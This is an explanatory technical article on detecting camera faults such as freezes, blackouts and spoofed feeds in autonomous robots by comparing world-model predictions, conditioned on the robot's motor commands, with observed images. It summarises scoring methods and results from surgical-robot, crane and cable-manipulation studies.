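# Detecting sensor anomalies by comparing predicted and observed camera data in autonomous robots

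## What does it mean to check a camera against a robot's own commands?

Autonomous robots use cameras to find objects, avoid people and track their own progress through a task. Dirt or a hand can cover the lens, a communication fault can stop new frames from arriving, and an attacker can replace the live feed. These are all sensor anomalies, meaning that the sensor's output differs from what a working sensor would report, whatever the cause. A black frame is easy to recognise. A camera freeze, in which the camera keeps delivering the same old frame, is harder to recognise because the frame is a normal image that is out of date.

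The commands a robot sends to its motors indicate what its camera should show next. A command to turn left should make the scene slide to the right, and a command to close the gripper should bring the fingers together in the image. A model that captures these regularities can predict the next image, and software can raise an alarm when the actual image differs too much from the prediction.

Models of this kind are called action-conditioned because they predict future observations from both past observations and the robot's commands. Most recent work uses a world model, a learned model of how an environment changes over time. *Exploring the Potential of World Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Bogdoll, Bosch and colleagues, 2023) defines a world model as one that compresses each observation into a latent (a short list of numbers that represents the image), predicts how the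 latent changes after an action, and can turn a latent back into an image.

Frozen images deserve attention because robots cope with them badly. Suh, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Blackout vs. Freeze*, gave black or frozen camera images to two vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. With the fixed scene camera blacked out, the models completed 28.9% and 51.6% of simulated tasks. With the same camera frozen, both completed less than 10%, and with the wrist camera frozen, they completed at most 3.6%. During the first 20 steps of a wrist-camera freeze, the movement commands pointed in almost exactly the same direction as they would have with a working camera. By steps 50 to 79, they no longer did. Suh and colleagues did not test a detector, but their result implies a short period in which the image and the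 commands each look normal and only the relation between them is wrong.

### The basic loop

The camera takes an image, and the robot's controller issues a command. The model uses the recent images and that command to predict the next image or, more often, the next latent. The robot then moves, and the camera takes a new image. The monitor computes the prediction error, which is the difference between the predicted and observed image or latent, and raises an alarm if the error is above a threshold. Otherwise, the new image is added to the history and the cycle repeats.

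Domberg and Schildbach (2025) describe a simple version of this loop in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*. They keep the world model that helped train a robot's controller, although developers usually discard that model after training. At every time step, the model forecasts the next 16 steps using the commands the controller would probably issue. After those steps, the monitor averages the absolute differences between the forecast and what happened. In a simulated moon landing with image input, they gave the spacecraft an unexpected push. The predicted images showed it continuing its descent, while the observed images showed it flying off to the right. Subtracting one from the other produced a map of where they differed.

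Whether an observation produces a large error depends on what the model has learned. Developers usually train it on nominal data, meaning recordings of normal, successful operation, so that it predicts normal behaviour well and other behaviour badly. This is useful because nobody can record every possible camera fault in advance, but an alarm only means that something differs from the recordings. Bogdoll and colleagues also point out that large collections of real driving data contain unlabelled oddities, and a model trained on them may later treat the same oddities as normal.

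A monitor's detection rate is the share of faulty or failed runs that trigger an alarm, and its false alarm rate is the share of normal runs that do. Judging a monitor requires both, because one that always raises an alarm has a perfect detection rate. Studies count detections and false alarms differently. In *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) count a detection only if the score crosses the threshold at or after the labelled start of the failure, but they count an alarm at any point in a successful run as false. By these rules, their main detector, which used wrist-camera images, caught 95.6% of 320 failed runs and raised false alarms in 2 of 80 successful ones.

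### A turning camera

Suppose a camera has a 60-degree field of view across 640 pixels and records 30 frames per second, and the robot receives a command to turn at 10 degrees per second. The camera turns by 10 ÷ 30, or a third of a degree, between frames. Each degree takes up 640 ÷ 60 ≈ 10.7 pixels on average, so the scene should shift by about 3.6 pixels per frame. An ideal pinhole lens stretches the picture towards the sides, so the shift is roughly 3.2 pixels at the centre and 4.3 at the edge. If the camera turns on the spot, the distance of the objects doesn't affect the shift. If it also moved sideways, near objects would shift further than distant ones, and the model would need some representation of the room's layout.

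If the camera now freezes, the model still predicts a shift of about 3.6 pixels but the image shows none, and the mismatch reveals the fault. In front of a blank wall, a shift this small would hardly change the picture, so forecasting further ahead can help. After one second the robot has turned 10 degrees, and the scene should have moved by about 107 pixels, a sixth of the image width. The error grows this large only if the forecast starts from a frame captured before the freeze. A model that restarts from the latest frame will produce the same small error each time.

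Identical frames are suspicious here only because the robot should be turning. If it had been commanded to stand still, the frames would match the prediction, and the frozen camera would produce no error.

### Residuals in control engineering

Control engineers tested sensors this way long before anyone could predict images. They write equations for a machine, calculate what each sensor should read, and subtract that from the actual reading. The difference, which they call the residual, is the same quantity as the prediction error. *A survey of design methods for failure detection in dynamic systems* (1975) already covered statistical tests on "filter innovations", the differences between the measurements a filter predicts and the ones it receives.

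The residual would ideally be zero in normal operation, but noise prevents this. *Attack-Aware Multi-Sensor Integration Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation Systems* (Lee, Cho and Min, 2017) describes the choice of threshold as a compromise between detecting true attacks and avoiding false alarms. Lee, Cho and Min simulated a car that combined satellite and inertial navigation, and shifted its satellite position by 10 metres forty seconds into the drive. A test that adds up residuals over time crossed its threshold as soon as the attack began.

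Guo, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Exploiting Physical Dynamics to Detect Actuator and Sensor Attacks in Mobile Robots*, applied the idea to a real two-wheeled robot. Their method rests on two equations:

xₖ = f(xₖ₋₁, uₖ₋₁) + noise

zₖ = h(xₖ) + noise

Here x is the robot's state (its position and heading), u is the command and z is the set of sensor readings. The function f describes how a command changes the state, and h gives the readings expected in a given state. Applying f and then h predicts the readings that should follow a command.

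The robot had a wheel encoder, a laser range finder and an indoor positioning system. The software tested several hypotheses in parallel about which sensors were trustworthy. For each hypothesis, it used the trusted sensors to work out where the robot was and whether the wheels had carried out the command, then checked the remaining sensors against the result. It then selected the most probable hypothesis. Across 11 attack scenarios and 9 clean runs, false positives averaged 0.86% and false negatives 0.97%, and the software took 0.35 seconds on average to detect a sensor attack. Guo and colleagues calculated these error rates over moments in time rather than whole runs, so they are not directly comparable with rates per run. The method needs at least one uncorrupted sensor.

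None of the three sensors was a camera, and it is hard to see how raw camera images could have been added. For a wheel encoder, h is short because the reading depends on little besides the robot's own motion. For a camera, h would have to produce every pixel, or 921,600 numbers for a 640 by 480 colour image. Those numbers depend on the shape, material and lighting of everything in view, including things that move on their own. The robot's position and heading include almost none of this information, and nobody can write equations for an arbitrary room. Guo and colleagues also require that the trusted sensors be enough to reconstruct the whole state. A magnetometer alone fails this requirement because it measures only heading, and a single camera would also fail it if the state had to include the entire visible scene.

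Engineers can avoid the problem by reducing the image to a few landmarks. NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly* describes how the Ingenuity Mars helicopter did this. For each new frame, the navigation software predicted where recognisable surface features such as rocks and sand ripples should appear, then measured where they did appear. It used the differences to correct its estimate of the helicopter's motion. The predictions came from measured accelerations and rotations rather than from commands, but the comparison is otherwise the same. Tracking only landmarks discards most of the image, so a fault that leaves them in place could go unnoticed.

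A learned model replaces both f and h. It is trained on recordings to predict how images change after commands. In *How Uncertain Is My Action?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) place their method in the classical statistical approach to fault detection, "with the physical model replaced by a learned one".

Learned models do not always detect anomalies better than a conventional physics simulator. Beddow, Mavroghenis and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)*, monitored a real crane through cameras, but their software first converted the images into joint positions and operator commands, which a simulator could work with. They measured average precision, which summarizes detection quality over all thresholds. A perfect detector scores 1, and a random signal scored 0.17. The simulator scored 0.45, and two learned models that used only prediction error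 scored 0.41 and 0.53. A learned model that also estimated hidden properties of the crane, such as motor strength, scored 0.77. The simulator was competitive once the images had been converted, but learning still works when nobody can write down h, which is the stronger reason to use it.

### Monitors that leave the commands out

*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) observes that existing monitors commonly estimate risk from the current observation or from signals inside the policy (the program that chooses the robot's commands), without predicting what the proposed actions will lead to.

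Some monitors judge whether a single frame looks unusual compared with the training images. This catches a black frame or a strange object, but not an ordinary frame that appears at the wrong moment. Detecting that kind of error requires checking the frame against the robot's commands. *Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an object resting on a table. This view is expected before a grasp, is evidence of a missed grasp after a command to lift the object, and is expected again after a command to put it down.

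Other monitors predict video from earlier frames alone, so their predictions can only continue the motion in those frames. When the camera freezes, such a monitor may predict continued motion, and the sudden stop could trigger an alarm. But once its short history contains only identical frames, the natural prediction is another identical frame, which matches the frozen camera's output.

A monitor can also watch the policy instead of the image. If several separately trained copies of a policy propose different movements, or if one policy's proposals vary widely, the monitor treats this as a sign that the robot is in unfamiliar circumstances. A frozen frame may not affect the policy at first, because the picture is familiar, and Suh and colleagues found that the early commands barely change.

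Huang and colleagues tested all of these types of monitor on the same ten recordings, in which the camera froze while a real surgical robot was inserting a shunt, a small tube. Their action-conditioned detector raised an alarm in all ten recordings when it used the fixed camera and in nine when it used the wrist camera. Without the commands, the same design detected the freeze in only two recordings with either camera. Two monitors that score individual observations detected at most one of the ten freezes, and two that measure the policy's uncertainty detected none. Ten runs of one task are a small sample, but the gap between nine or ten detections and two is unlikely to be due to chance.

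Plain prediction error from the same action-conditioned model caught only two or three of the ten, so detection depends heavily on how the monitor scores the mismatch. Huang and colleagues concede that dedicated checks may suffice for a fault as simple as a freeze. A few lines of code can test whether consecutive frames are identical, without a world model.

### What can cause a mismatch

A large prediction error shows that something has departed from the model's prediction, but it does not identify the cause. In the turning example, a jammed motor would look the same as a frozen camera, because in both cases the robot is commanded to turn and the image does not change.

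The camera may be at fault even when every individual picture is intact. On Ingenuity's sixth flight, in May 2021, the image pipeline lost one frame, and every later frame carried an inaccurate timestamp. The software therefore predicted the view for the wrong moment, treated the mismatch as the helicopter's motion, and kept correcting for what NASA calls "phantom errors". The helicopter tilted back and forth by more than 20 degrees before landing safely within about 5 metres of its target.

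A mismatch between predicted and observed images may come from the motors even when the camera works well. Li and colleagues used images from a real robot arm to identify an offset in its base joint that none of the joint sensors detected. Correcting for the offset cut the arm's reaching error from 36 millimetres to between 3 and 5. Their method uses the mismatch as evidence about the motors, much as Ingenuity's software used it as evidence about the helicopter's motion. Neither included a camera fault as a separate possible explanation.

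The surroundings can change too. A person may move an object, or the floor may become slippery. Domberg and Schildbach increased gravity by 50% in one simulation, and the prediction error rose each time the walking figure fell. The model itself may also be inaccurate. When they flew a real quadcopter, the error was larger and more erratic than in simulation, even in undisturbed flight, because their simulator reproduced the aircraft imperfectly. Both experiments used position and motion readings, not images. They conclude that their method can detect abnormal situations but cannot interpret them.

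This ambiguity affects how to interpret published results, because many detectors are designed to detect failed tasks and catch sensor faults, if at all, as one cause among several. *MAIA* (2026) describes robot execution monitoring as a search for deviations that may indicate anomalous interactions or impending task failures. Zhang and colleagues train their detector on labels that record only whether each run succeeded. Their detector uses an action-conditioned model, but it passes the model's predictions to a classifier and never subtracts them from the observed images. Bogdoll and colleagues exclude sensor-level anomalies from their study. Beddow and colleagues removed runs with a blocked camera or a marker out of view so that their crane data would test only the detection of collisions and weakened motors.

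Even the surgical study, which includes deliberate camera faults, mostly tests other failures. Three of its 20 failure modes concern the camera: simulated blood over the image in two tasks, and the freeze in a third. These account for 50 of the 320 failed runs, so the 95.6% detection rate mostly measures how well the monitor catches dropped needles, poor grasps and misplaced instruments.

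## How does the robot predict its camera view, and how is the mismatch scored?

In the camera-freeze test by Huang and colleagues, the same trained model caught most of the freezes or missed most of them, depending on the score used. Engineers therefore have to choose separately a model that predicts the next view and a formula that turns the difference between the predicted and real views into one number. A nonconformity score is any number that grows as behaviour departs from normal, and prediction error is one kind.

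### From a camera frame to an error

Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *DINO-WM*, built a world model for planning a robot's movements. They did not use it as a monitor, but a monitor needs nearly the same steps:

1. An encoder turns the current image into a latent. Zhou and colleagues use DINOv2, an image network that others had already trained. It divides the picture into small patches and describes each patch with a list of numbers.
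2. The software gathers the latents of the last few frames and the commands from the same period. A small network converts each command into a list of numbers, which the software attaches to the description of every patch.
3. A predictor network computes the next latent from this history.
4. The robot carries out the command, the camera takes a new image, and the same encoder turns that image into a latent.
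5. The monitor compares the predicted latent with the real one.

In symbols:

zₜ = enc(oₜ)

ẑₜ₊₁ = pred(zₜ₋ₖ, …, zₜ; aₜ₋ₖ, …, aₜ)

eₜ₊₁ = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − enc(oₜ₊₁)‖²

Here, o is an image, z is its latent, a is a command, and k is the number of earlier frames in the history. A hat marks a predicted value. The squared double bars mean that the monitor squares the difference in each number and adds the results.

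Zhou and colleagues train the predictor by minimising this same error on recorded data. This lowers the error on data that resembles the recordings, so a monitor can use the training loss as its mismatch score.

A low error doesn't prove that the predictor uses the commands, because it could be predicting from the images alone. *No Gaussian Required* (2026) describes a check that keeps the images from a recorded clip, replaces the commands with those from a different clip, and divides the new error by the original one. A ratio of 1 would mean that the wrong commands did not change the error. On two simulated manipulation tasks, both models produced errors far above normal with the swapped commands. The ratios cannot be used to rank models, though, because a model whose normal error is close to zero will have a very large ratio whatever its quality.

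### Why most systems compare latents

Some models still predict full images. *Beyond the Happy Path* (2026) studies models that generate the colour frames that should follow a starting picture, given a record of the gripper's positions. Recent monitors more often predict only a latent representation of the image, including several in the survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026).

One reason to predict a latent instead of an image is that it takes less computation. Huang and colleagues reduce a 224 by 224 colour image, which contains 150,528 numbers, to a latent of 2,048 numbers. Predicting the latent also makes it unnecessary to generate an image. Zhou and colleagues use a decoder to turn latents back into images, but only so that people can inspect the predictions. Performance got worse when they let the decoder's errors influence the predictor during training.

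Pixel differences can also score a harmless change higher than an important one. If brighter lighting raises every pixel in a 640 by 480 image by 2 levels on a scale of 255, the average pixel error is 2. If the lighting stays the same but a needle covering 200 pixels is missing, and those pixels change by 100 levels, the average error is 200 × 100 ÷ 307,200, or about 0.07. The lighting change therefore scores roughly 30 times as high as the missing needle. An encoder that has learned to represent objects may reverse that order, but this isn't guaranteed.

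Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026) compared pixel and latent prediction error in *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*. Their robot pointed a camera at gauges, and the monitor sorted 135 test videos into good readings, known failures such as a partly hidden gauge, and unfamiliar conditions such as shadows, glare and blur. It sorted about 91% of each group correctly using latent error, compared with 40–49% using pixel error. A higher threshold lowered these figures to 76–89% for latent error and 19–38% for pixel error.

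Ho and colleagues attribute the poor pixel result to their encoder and decoder, which came from NVIDIA's Cosmos system. Both had been trained to reconstruct video, and they did so well enough that even failed inspections produced little error. Bogdoll and colleagues warned in 2023 that well-trained autoencoders can reconstruct things they have never seen. The gauge model received no commands because a person was steering the robot, so the experiment compares latents with pixels but does not test action conditioning.

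The drawback is that a monitor cannot detect what the encoder discards. If an image with a faint smear and a clean image have the same latent, they will have the same prediction error. This matters more for sensor anomalies than for failed tasks, because developers often want encoders to ignore small flaws in an image. It is mildly reassuring that when Ho and colleagues halved the width and height of the images, their monitor correctly classified 94% of the shadowed, glaring and blurred videos, up from 91%.

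### Comparing motion

*Using Visual Anomaly Detection for Task Execution Monitoring* (Thoduka, Gall and Plöger, 2021) compared predicted and observed motion, before pretrained encoders were common in this field. The robot placed a book on a shelf while its head camera recorded the scene. For each pair of frames, the software computed the optical flow, which is how far each pixel appears to have moved horizontally and vertically.

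The robot's joint sensors showed how its camera had moved, so geometry could supply part of the prediction. A point at pixel position x should next appear at

x′ = K R K⁻¹ x + K t / Z

where R is the camera's rotation, t its change of position, K a matrix describing the lens, and Z the distance to the point. When the camera only rotates, t is zero and the distance drops out, as in the turning example. The software compared this expected shift with the shift that best lined up the two real images. It also rendered a 3D model of the robot's arm from the camera's viewpoint and compared the rendered arm's motion with the real one's.

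A neural network with about five million parameters handled motion that geometry could not predict, such as the book settling on the shelf. It predicted the current optical flow from an earlier flow image, without using the commands. The network made 40 predictions for each frame, and the software kept the smallest error, so a movement only had to match one prediction.

Thoduka and colleagues trained their model on 48 successful runs and tested it on 7 successful and 60 anomalous ones. The anomalies included falling books, pushes to the robot and a covered camera. They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is 1 for perfect separation of normal and anomalous frames and 0.5 for guessing. The learned prediction alone reached an AUC of 0.752, and adding the camera's own motion raised this to 0.804. The arm comparison made no difference, probably because the arm moved as its joint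 sensors indicated in these tests. The method missed a book that was nearly slipping out of the gripper because nothing was moving yet.

This design should easily catch a frozen camera on a moving robot, because the geometry would predict a shift and the images would show none. Because the prediction uses measured joint positions, it would also be zero if a jammed motor kept the camera still, so the check would not mistake the motor fault for a camera fault. But the check depends on accurate joint sensors, and Thoduka and colleagues had no people or other unrelated movement in the background.

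### Recurrent state-space models

The recurrent state-space model predicts latents and keeps a running memory. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, introduced it, and the later Dreamer family of robot-learning and game-playing systems kept the design. In the notation of DreamerV2, it has four main parts:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

ẑₜ ~ p(ẑₜ | hₜ)

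zₜ ~ q(zₜ | hₜ, oₜ)

ôₜ ~ p(ôₜ | hₜ, zₜ)

The memory h combines everything up to the latest command. The model uses h alone to produce the prior, a probability distribution over the current latent. Once the camera image o arrives, the encoder q produces the posterior, a revised distribution. The last line decodes a latent into an image. The symbol ~ means the value is a random draw from the distribution.

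Hafner and colleagues argue that the model needs both the fixed memory and the random draw. If the model has only the memory, it predicts exactly one future from each history, so it cannot represent a situation that might develop in two ways. Without the memory, the model has trouble retaining information over many steps.

The model is trained to reconstruct each image and to minimise the KL divergence (how much one probability distribution differs from another) between posterior and prior. Minimising this divergence trains the prior to predict what the image will show. The divergence term covers only one step at a time, and Hafner and colleagues note that a model of limited size trained this way may not be the best at forecasting many steps ahead. This is a concern for any monitor that forecasts further ahead so that a small mismatch can grow.

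### Transformers on a frozen encoder

A recurrent state-space model trains its encoder together with the rest of the model. DINO-WM freezes its encoder, so only the predictor has to learn about the robot. The predictor is a transformer, a network in which each part of the input can draw on every other part. Each patch in the predicted frame can use all patches from the earlier frames, so the model can follow an object as it moves across the picture.

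This arrangement needs much less training on robot data, and the encoder cannot drift towards latents that are easy to predict but uninformative. But the basic version does not use random sampling, so it returns only one prediction for each history. In a common extension, the transformer outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each number in the latent, and the standard deviation represents the prediction's uncertainty.

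It is unclear whether the architecture matters much for detection. Beddow and colleagues built their full crane monitor with each of the two designs, and its average precision with camera data differed by only 0.01. Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, found a larger gap in an Atari game with invisible cars. A recurrent model separated normal from altered play with an AUC of at least 0.99, compared with 0.771 for a transformer. They link the transformer's weaker result to situations that were rare in its training.

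### Flow matching

Flow matching can represent several clusters of outcomes, while a mean and standard deviation describe only one. A flow-matching model is trained to transform random noise step by step into a plausible latent.

During training, the software draws a random noise vector x₀ and takes a real future latent x₁ from the recordings. It mixes them in proportion τ, a number between 0 and 1:

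x_τ = (1 − τ) x₀ + τ x₁

The network F receives the mixture, the value of τ and the context c, which consists of the recent latents and commands. It learns to output the direction x₁ − x₀ from the noise to the real latent. After training, the software can start from fresh noise and follow the network's directions from τ = 0 to τ = 1. Different starting noise leads to different possible futures.

Huang and colleagues encode camera images with DINOv2 and compress the result further with an autoencoder to produce latents. Their network uses four past latents and four commands to predict the latent four steps ahead, about 0.4 seconds on their real robot. Each of the two cameras has its own branch of the network, and the branches share the part that processes commands. In their tests, the method detected fewer failures when the prediction horizon was very short, which fits the idea that a deviation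 needs time to become visible.

### The scores

The simplest score is the average pixel error,

(1/N) Σ |ôᵢ − oᵢ|

over the N pixel values. It assumes that equal changes in brightness are equally important wherever they occur. Zollicoffer and colleagues use a variant that compares two decoded images, one from the prior and one from the posterior, so blur from the decoder affects both. A perceptual error passes the predicted and real images through an image-recognition network φ and compares its internal outputs, ‖φ(ô) − φ(o)‖². This makes the score less sensitive to small shifts and textures, on the assumption that φ responds to the faults that matter.

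Latent squared error is the quantity e from the pipeline above. It treats every number in the latent as equally important and predictable, and it assumes there is one correct answer.

Beddow and colleagues relax the assumption of equal predictability by dividing each error by the standard deviation that the model predicted for it:

(1/N) Σ |s − ŝ| / σ̂

Here s is the observed state and N is the number of recent time steps. They apply this formula to the crane's joint positions, but it also works for latents. An error of 2 raises the score much more when the predicted margin of error is 0.5 than when it is 4. However, σ̂ may grow because something is wrong, and dividing by it then hides part of the evidence. Noise also remains a problem. Using prediction error alone, the crane's recurrent and transformer models reached average precisions of 0.86 and 0.84 with accurate motion-capture measurements,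 far higher than with camera estimates.

Predictive uncertainty uses the standard deviations by themselves:

(1/n) Σ σ̂ᵢ

for the n numbers in the predicted latent. The new frame does not appear in this formula. The score depends on earlier frames and commands, so it measures how familiar the situation was before the frame arrived. An abnormal frame can affect it only afterwards, once that frame has become part of the history. If a frozen image looks ordinary and the model is confident about what follows, the score may stay low throughout the fault.

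Bayesian surprise compares the model's beliefs before and after the image:

KL[ q(zₜ | hₜ, oₜ) ‖ p(zₜ | hₜ) ]

Suppose the latent is one number, and the prior and posterior are both bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. If the image moves the mean from 0 to 3, the surprise is 3² ÷ 2 = 4.5. If the prior had a standard deviation of 3, the surprise would be only about 1.15, because the wider prior already covered that value. The score depends on the encoder giving an abnormal image a posterior far from the prior. Training may make this less likely, because it pulls the two together and includes no abnormal images.

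Zollicoffer and colleagues compared Bayesian surprise with their pixel error, using the same DreamerV2 model for both. They permanently changed the rules or appearance of simulated environments, for example by altering friction or adding noise. Bayesian surprise had the higher AUC in 9 of 12 altered Atari games and 23 of 24 altered control tasks. In the other 3 games, both methods had AUCs of at least 0.99. Few of the changes resembled a camera fault.

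Inverse transport requires a flow-matching model. The monitor takes the real latent, sets x₁ = zₜ, and follows the learned flow backward to τ = 0:

dx/dτ = F(x, τ, c)

r = ‖x₀ / σ‖²

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise used in training. A latent that fits the history and commands should lead back to an ordinary noise vector, whereas an abnormal one should end up unusually far from the centre. "Far" depends on the number of dimensions. With 2,048 numbers and a perfect model, normal frames would score around 2,048, give or take 64. The score relies on the flow behaving sensibly for latents unlike any in training.

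### Two equally likely futures

Suppose a robot releases a block that is equally likely to tip left or right. The latent is a single number, centred on −1 if the block tips left and +1 if it tips right, with a scatter of 0.1. A model trained to minimise squared error will predict the average, 0, which corresponds to neither outcome. Both normal outcomes then have an error of about 1, while an abnormal image with a latent of 0, perhaps showing the block balanced on its edge, has an error of 0.

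A model that always predicts the same outcome does no better. If it predicts +1, every normal fall to the left has an error of 4. The threshold must be above 4, or half of all normal runs will raise a false alarm. An abnormal latent of 1.5 then goes undetected, because its error is only 0.25.

The table gives the scores for an ideal version of each method. The Bayesian surprise scores use a bell-curve prior centred on 0 and a posterior centred on the observed value with a standard deviation of 0.1.

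| Score | Tips left (−1) | Tips right (+1) | Abnormal (1.5) | Abnormal (0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, predicting 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.25 | 0 |
| Squared error, predicting +1 | 4 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Error ÷ predicted standard deviation | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Predictive uncertainty | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bayesian surprise | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| Inverse transport | 0.45 | 0.45 | 26 | 0 |

Inverse transport separates 1.5 from the normal outcomes by a wide margin because the flow has learned that there is little scatter around each outcome. Huang and colleagues similarly explain its advantage over prediction error in their experiments by saying that error against one predicted latent may penalise valid variation.

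However, inverse transport also gives the balanced block a score of 0. The flow has to split the noise between the two outcomes, and the dividing line runs through the centre, where the score is lowest. A full probability calculation would detect the balanced block because, unlike the score, it accounts for how strongly the flow stretches the space around each point. Real latents have thousands of dimensions, and it is hard to know how often a fault would fall between two outcomes like this.

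Other methods can handle the gap. Thoduka and colleagues' method of keeping the best of many predictions would work here, since some predictions would fall near −1 and others near +1, but none near 0. DreamerV2 and its successor describe the latent with categories instead of bell curves. If "left" and "right" were categories with a predicted probability of one half each, either would have a surprise of ln 2, or about 0.7. If the encoder assigned an image to a category with a predicted probability of one in a thousand, the surprise would be 6.9.

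### Ward and colleagues' cable experiment

*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compares several scores on a remotely controlled two-armed robot handling cables in a data centre. The usual failure was a dropped cable, so the experiment tested how well the scores detect failed tasks, not sensor anomalies.

The model is a transformer built on the frozen Cosmos encoder, which Ho and colleagues also used. It receives images from the gripper cameras, 52 measurements of the robot's own state, and 41 command values for the motors and grippers. It outputs a mean and standard deviation for each number in the next latent. Because the encoder is already trained, only 569,700 parameters remain to be learned, compared with about 10 million for the competing neural networks.

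Ward and colleagues trained their model only on normal runs. The training loss combines errors in the latent, the decoded images and the robot's predicted state, plus terms that shape the predicted distribution. They started with one-step predictions and doubled the horizon every 16 passes through the data, up to 32 steps.

The dataset has 83 normal runs for training and validation, 7 more for setting the threshold, and 7 normal and 9 failed runs for evaluation. The monitor smoothed each score over time and used its highest value in a run. Ward and colleagues repeated the evaluation 32 times, each time dividing the 14 held-out normal runs differently between threshold-setting and testing. The table shows the average percentage of runs classified correctly using each score. For the total, it also shows the spread across the 32 repetitions.

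| Score | Normal runs | Failed runs | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| World-model uncertainty | 87.9 | 95.1 | 92.0 ± 6.4 |
| Flow-based density | 86.8 | 91.3 | 89.3 ± 6.8 |
| World-model prediction error | 88.3 | 87.5 | 87.9 ± 6.4 |
| Autoencoder similarity to normal data | 80.7 | 55.2 | 66.4 ± 6.1 |
| Autoencoder reconstruction error | 80.6 | 45.8 | 61.0 ± 4.2 |
| Distance from clusters | 66.9 | 34.4 | 48.6 ± 12.6 |
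| Smoothness of movement | 64.7 | 25.3 | 42.6 ± 6.8 |
| Random numbers | 55.3 | 25.7 | 38.7 ± 6.4 |

The flow-based density score comes from a separate model that learns which latents are common in normal runs. Ward and colleagues write that both of their own scores beat every competitor, but the density score did better than prediction error in their results.

The researchers expected uncertainty to be more reliable than prediction error because an abnormal situation can match a single prediction by chance, as the balanced block shows. They considered high predicted variance a steadier sign that the input is unlike the training data.

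One of their recorded failures also shows the weakness of using uncertainty to detect failures. The score rose whenever a cable head came into view and during three aborted attempts to grab it, though none of these was a failure. Ward and colleagues note that grab attempts are only a small part of the training data. The score also rose rapidly before the robot dropped the cable, which is useful for an early warning, but returned to normal once the cable was out of sight. One would expect this behavior from a measure of familiarity. Huang and colleagues found the opposite ranking with their own surgical model. Uncertainty detected fewer failures than prediction error, and inverse transport did much better than both. They estimated uncertainty from the spread of 16 sampled futures, so the two studies did not test identical scores.

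Sixteen runs are too few to show which score is better. Uncertainty and prediction error differ by 4.1 percentage points in the weighted total, and a single run accounts for 6.25. Repeating the evaluation 32 times does not add failures, because the same nine failed runs appear each time. Even a monitor that caught all nine could have a true detection rate as low as 66%, based on a 95% confidence interval. The gap between the world model and the autoencoder is harder to attribute to chance. The autoencoder's reconstruction error caught about four of the nine failures on average, while the world model's uncertainty caught between eight and nine.

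## Which faults does the check catch, and what do the commands contribute?

Huang and colleagues' surgical-robot study covers twenty kinds of failure, so it gives a much better idea of which faults a monitor catches than Ward and colleagues' nine failed runs. Huang and colleagues also built a version of their model without the robot's commands and tested it on the same runs, which shows what the commands add.

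### The surgical tasks

The robot performed four tasks. In simulation, it picked up a needle and placed a ring over a post. On the da Vinci Research Kit, a research platform based on a surgical robot, it pulled back a piece of artificial tissue and inserted a shunt. One operator demonstrated each simulated task 250 times and each real task 100 times. A policy learned to imitate the operator and then controlled the robot. The world model learned from 90% of the same demonstrations, which were all successful, so it had no examples of failure. A fixed camera showed the workspace and a wrist camera showed the area around the instrument's tip. The monitor scored the two views separately.

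Ninety of the 320 failures were the policy's own mistakes, such as gripping the needle insecurely or missing the post. The researchers caused the other 230. They opened the gripper mid-task, moved or restrained the tissue, and made objects slip. For the failure they call execution mismatch, they changed how far the instrument moved in response to a command and made commands along one axis also move it along another. They simulated blood by adding droplets and blur to both camera images, and simulated a camera freeze by repeating captured frames.

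The wrist-camera monitor's detection rate of 95.6% and false alarm rate of 2.5% come from a single trained model. When Huang and colleagues trained the model from four different random starting points, the averages were 93.4% and 4.7%, so their main model was slightly better than a typical one. For the failures that the monitor detected, the alarm came an average of 0.98 seconds after the failure began. The monitor caught 98.7% of the failures that the researchers caused but 87.8% of the policy's own mistakes, so its overall detection rate depends on the mix of failures in the test.

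### Removing the commands

The table shows how many failed runs the monitor detected with and without the commands. There were 20 runs of each simulated failure and 10 of each real one.

| Failure | Wrist, with commands | Wrist, without | Fixed, with commands | Fixed, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Needle pickup (20 runs each)** | | | | |
| Needle dropped | 20 | 17 | 12 | 17 |
| Insecure grasp | 18 | 13 | 0 | 14 |
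| Blood over the image | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Unfamiliar starting position | 20 | 20 | 3 | 10 |
| Execution mismatch | 20 | 11 | 2 | 2 |
| Needle slips | 20 | 19 | 15 | 18 |
| **Ring over post (20 runs each)** | | | | |
| Ring misaligned with post | 13 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Insecure grasp | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Ring dropped | 19 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Blood over the image | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Sideways drift | 20 | 20 | 1 | 1 |
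| Ring slips | 20 | 13 | 12 | 0 |
| **Tissue retraction (10 runs each)** | | | | |
| Grasp lost | 10 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Tissue held in place | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Tissue disturbed | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Stray needle | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Shunt insertion (10 runs each)** | | | | |
| Shunt misaligned | 8 | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| Shunt disturbed | 10 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Sideways drift | 10 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Camera freeze | 9 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
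| **All 320 failed runs** | **306** | **267** | **148** | **150** |
| **False alarms in 80 successful runs** | **2** | **3** | **0** | **2** |

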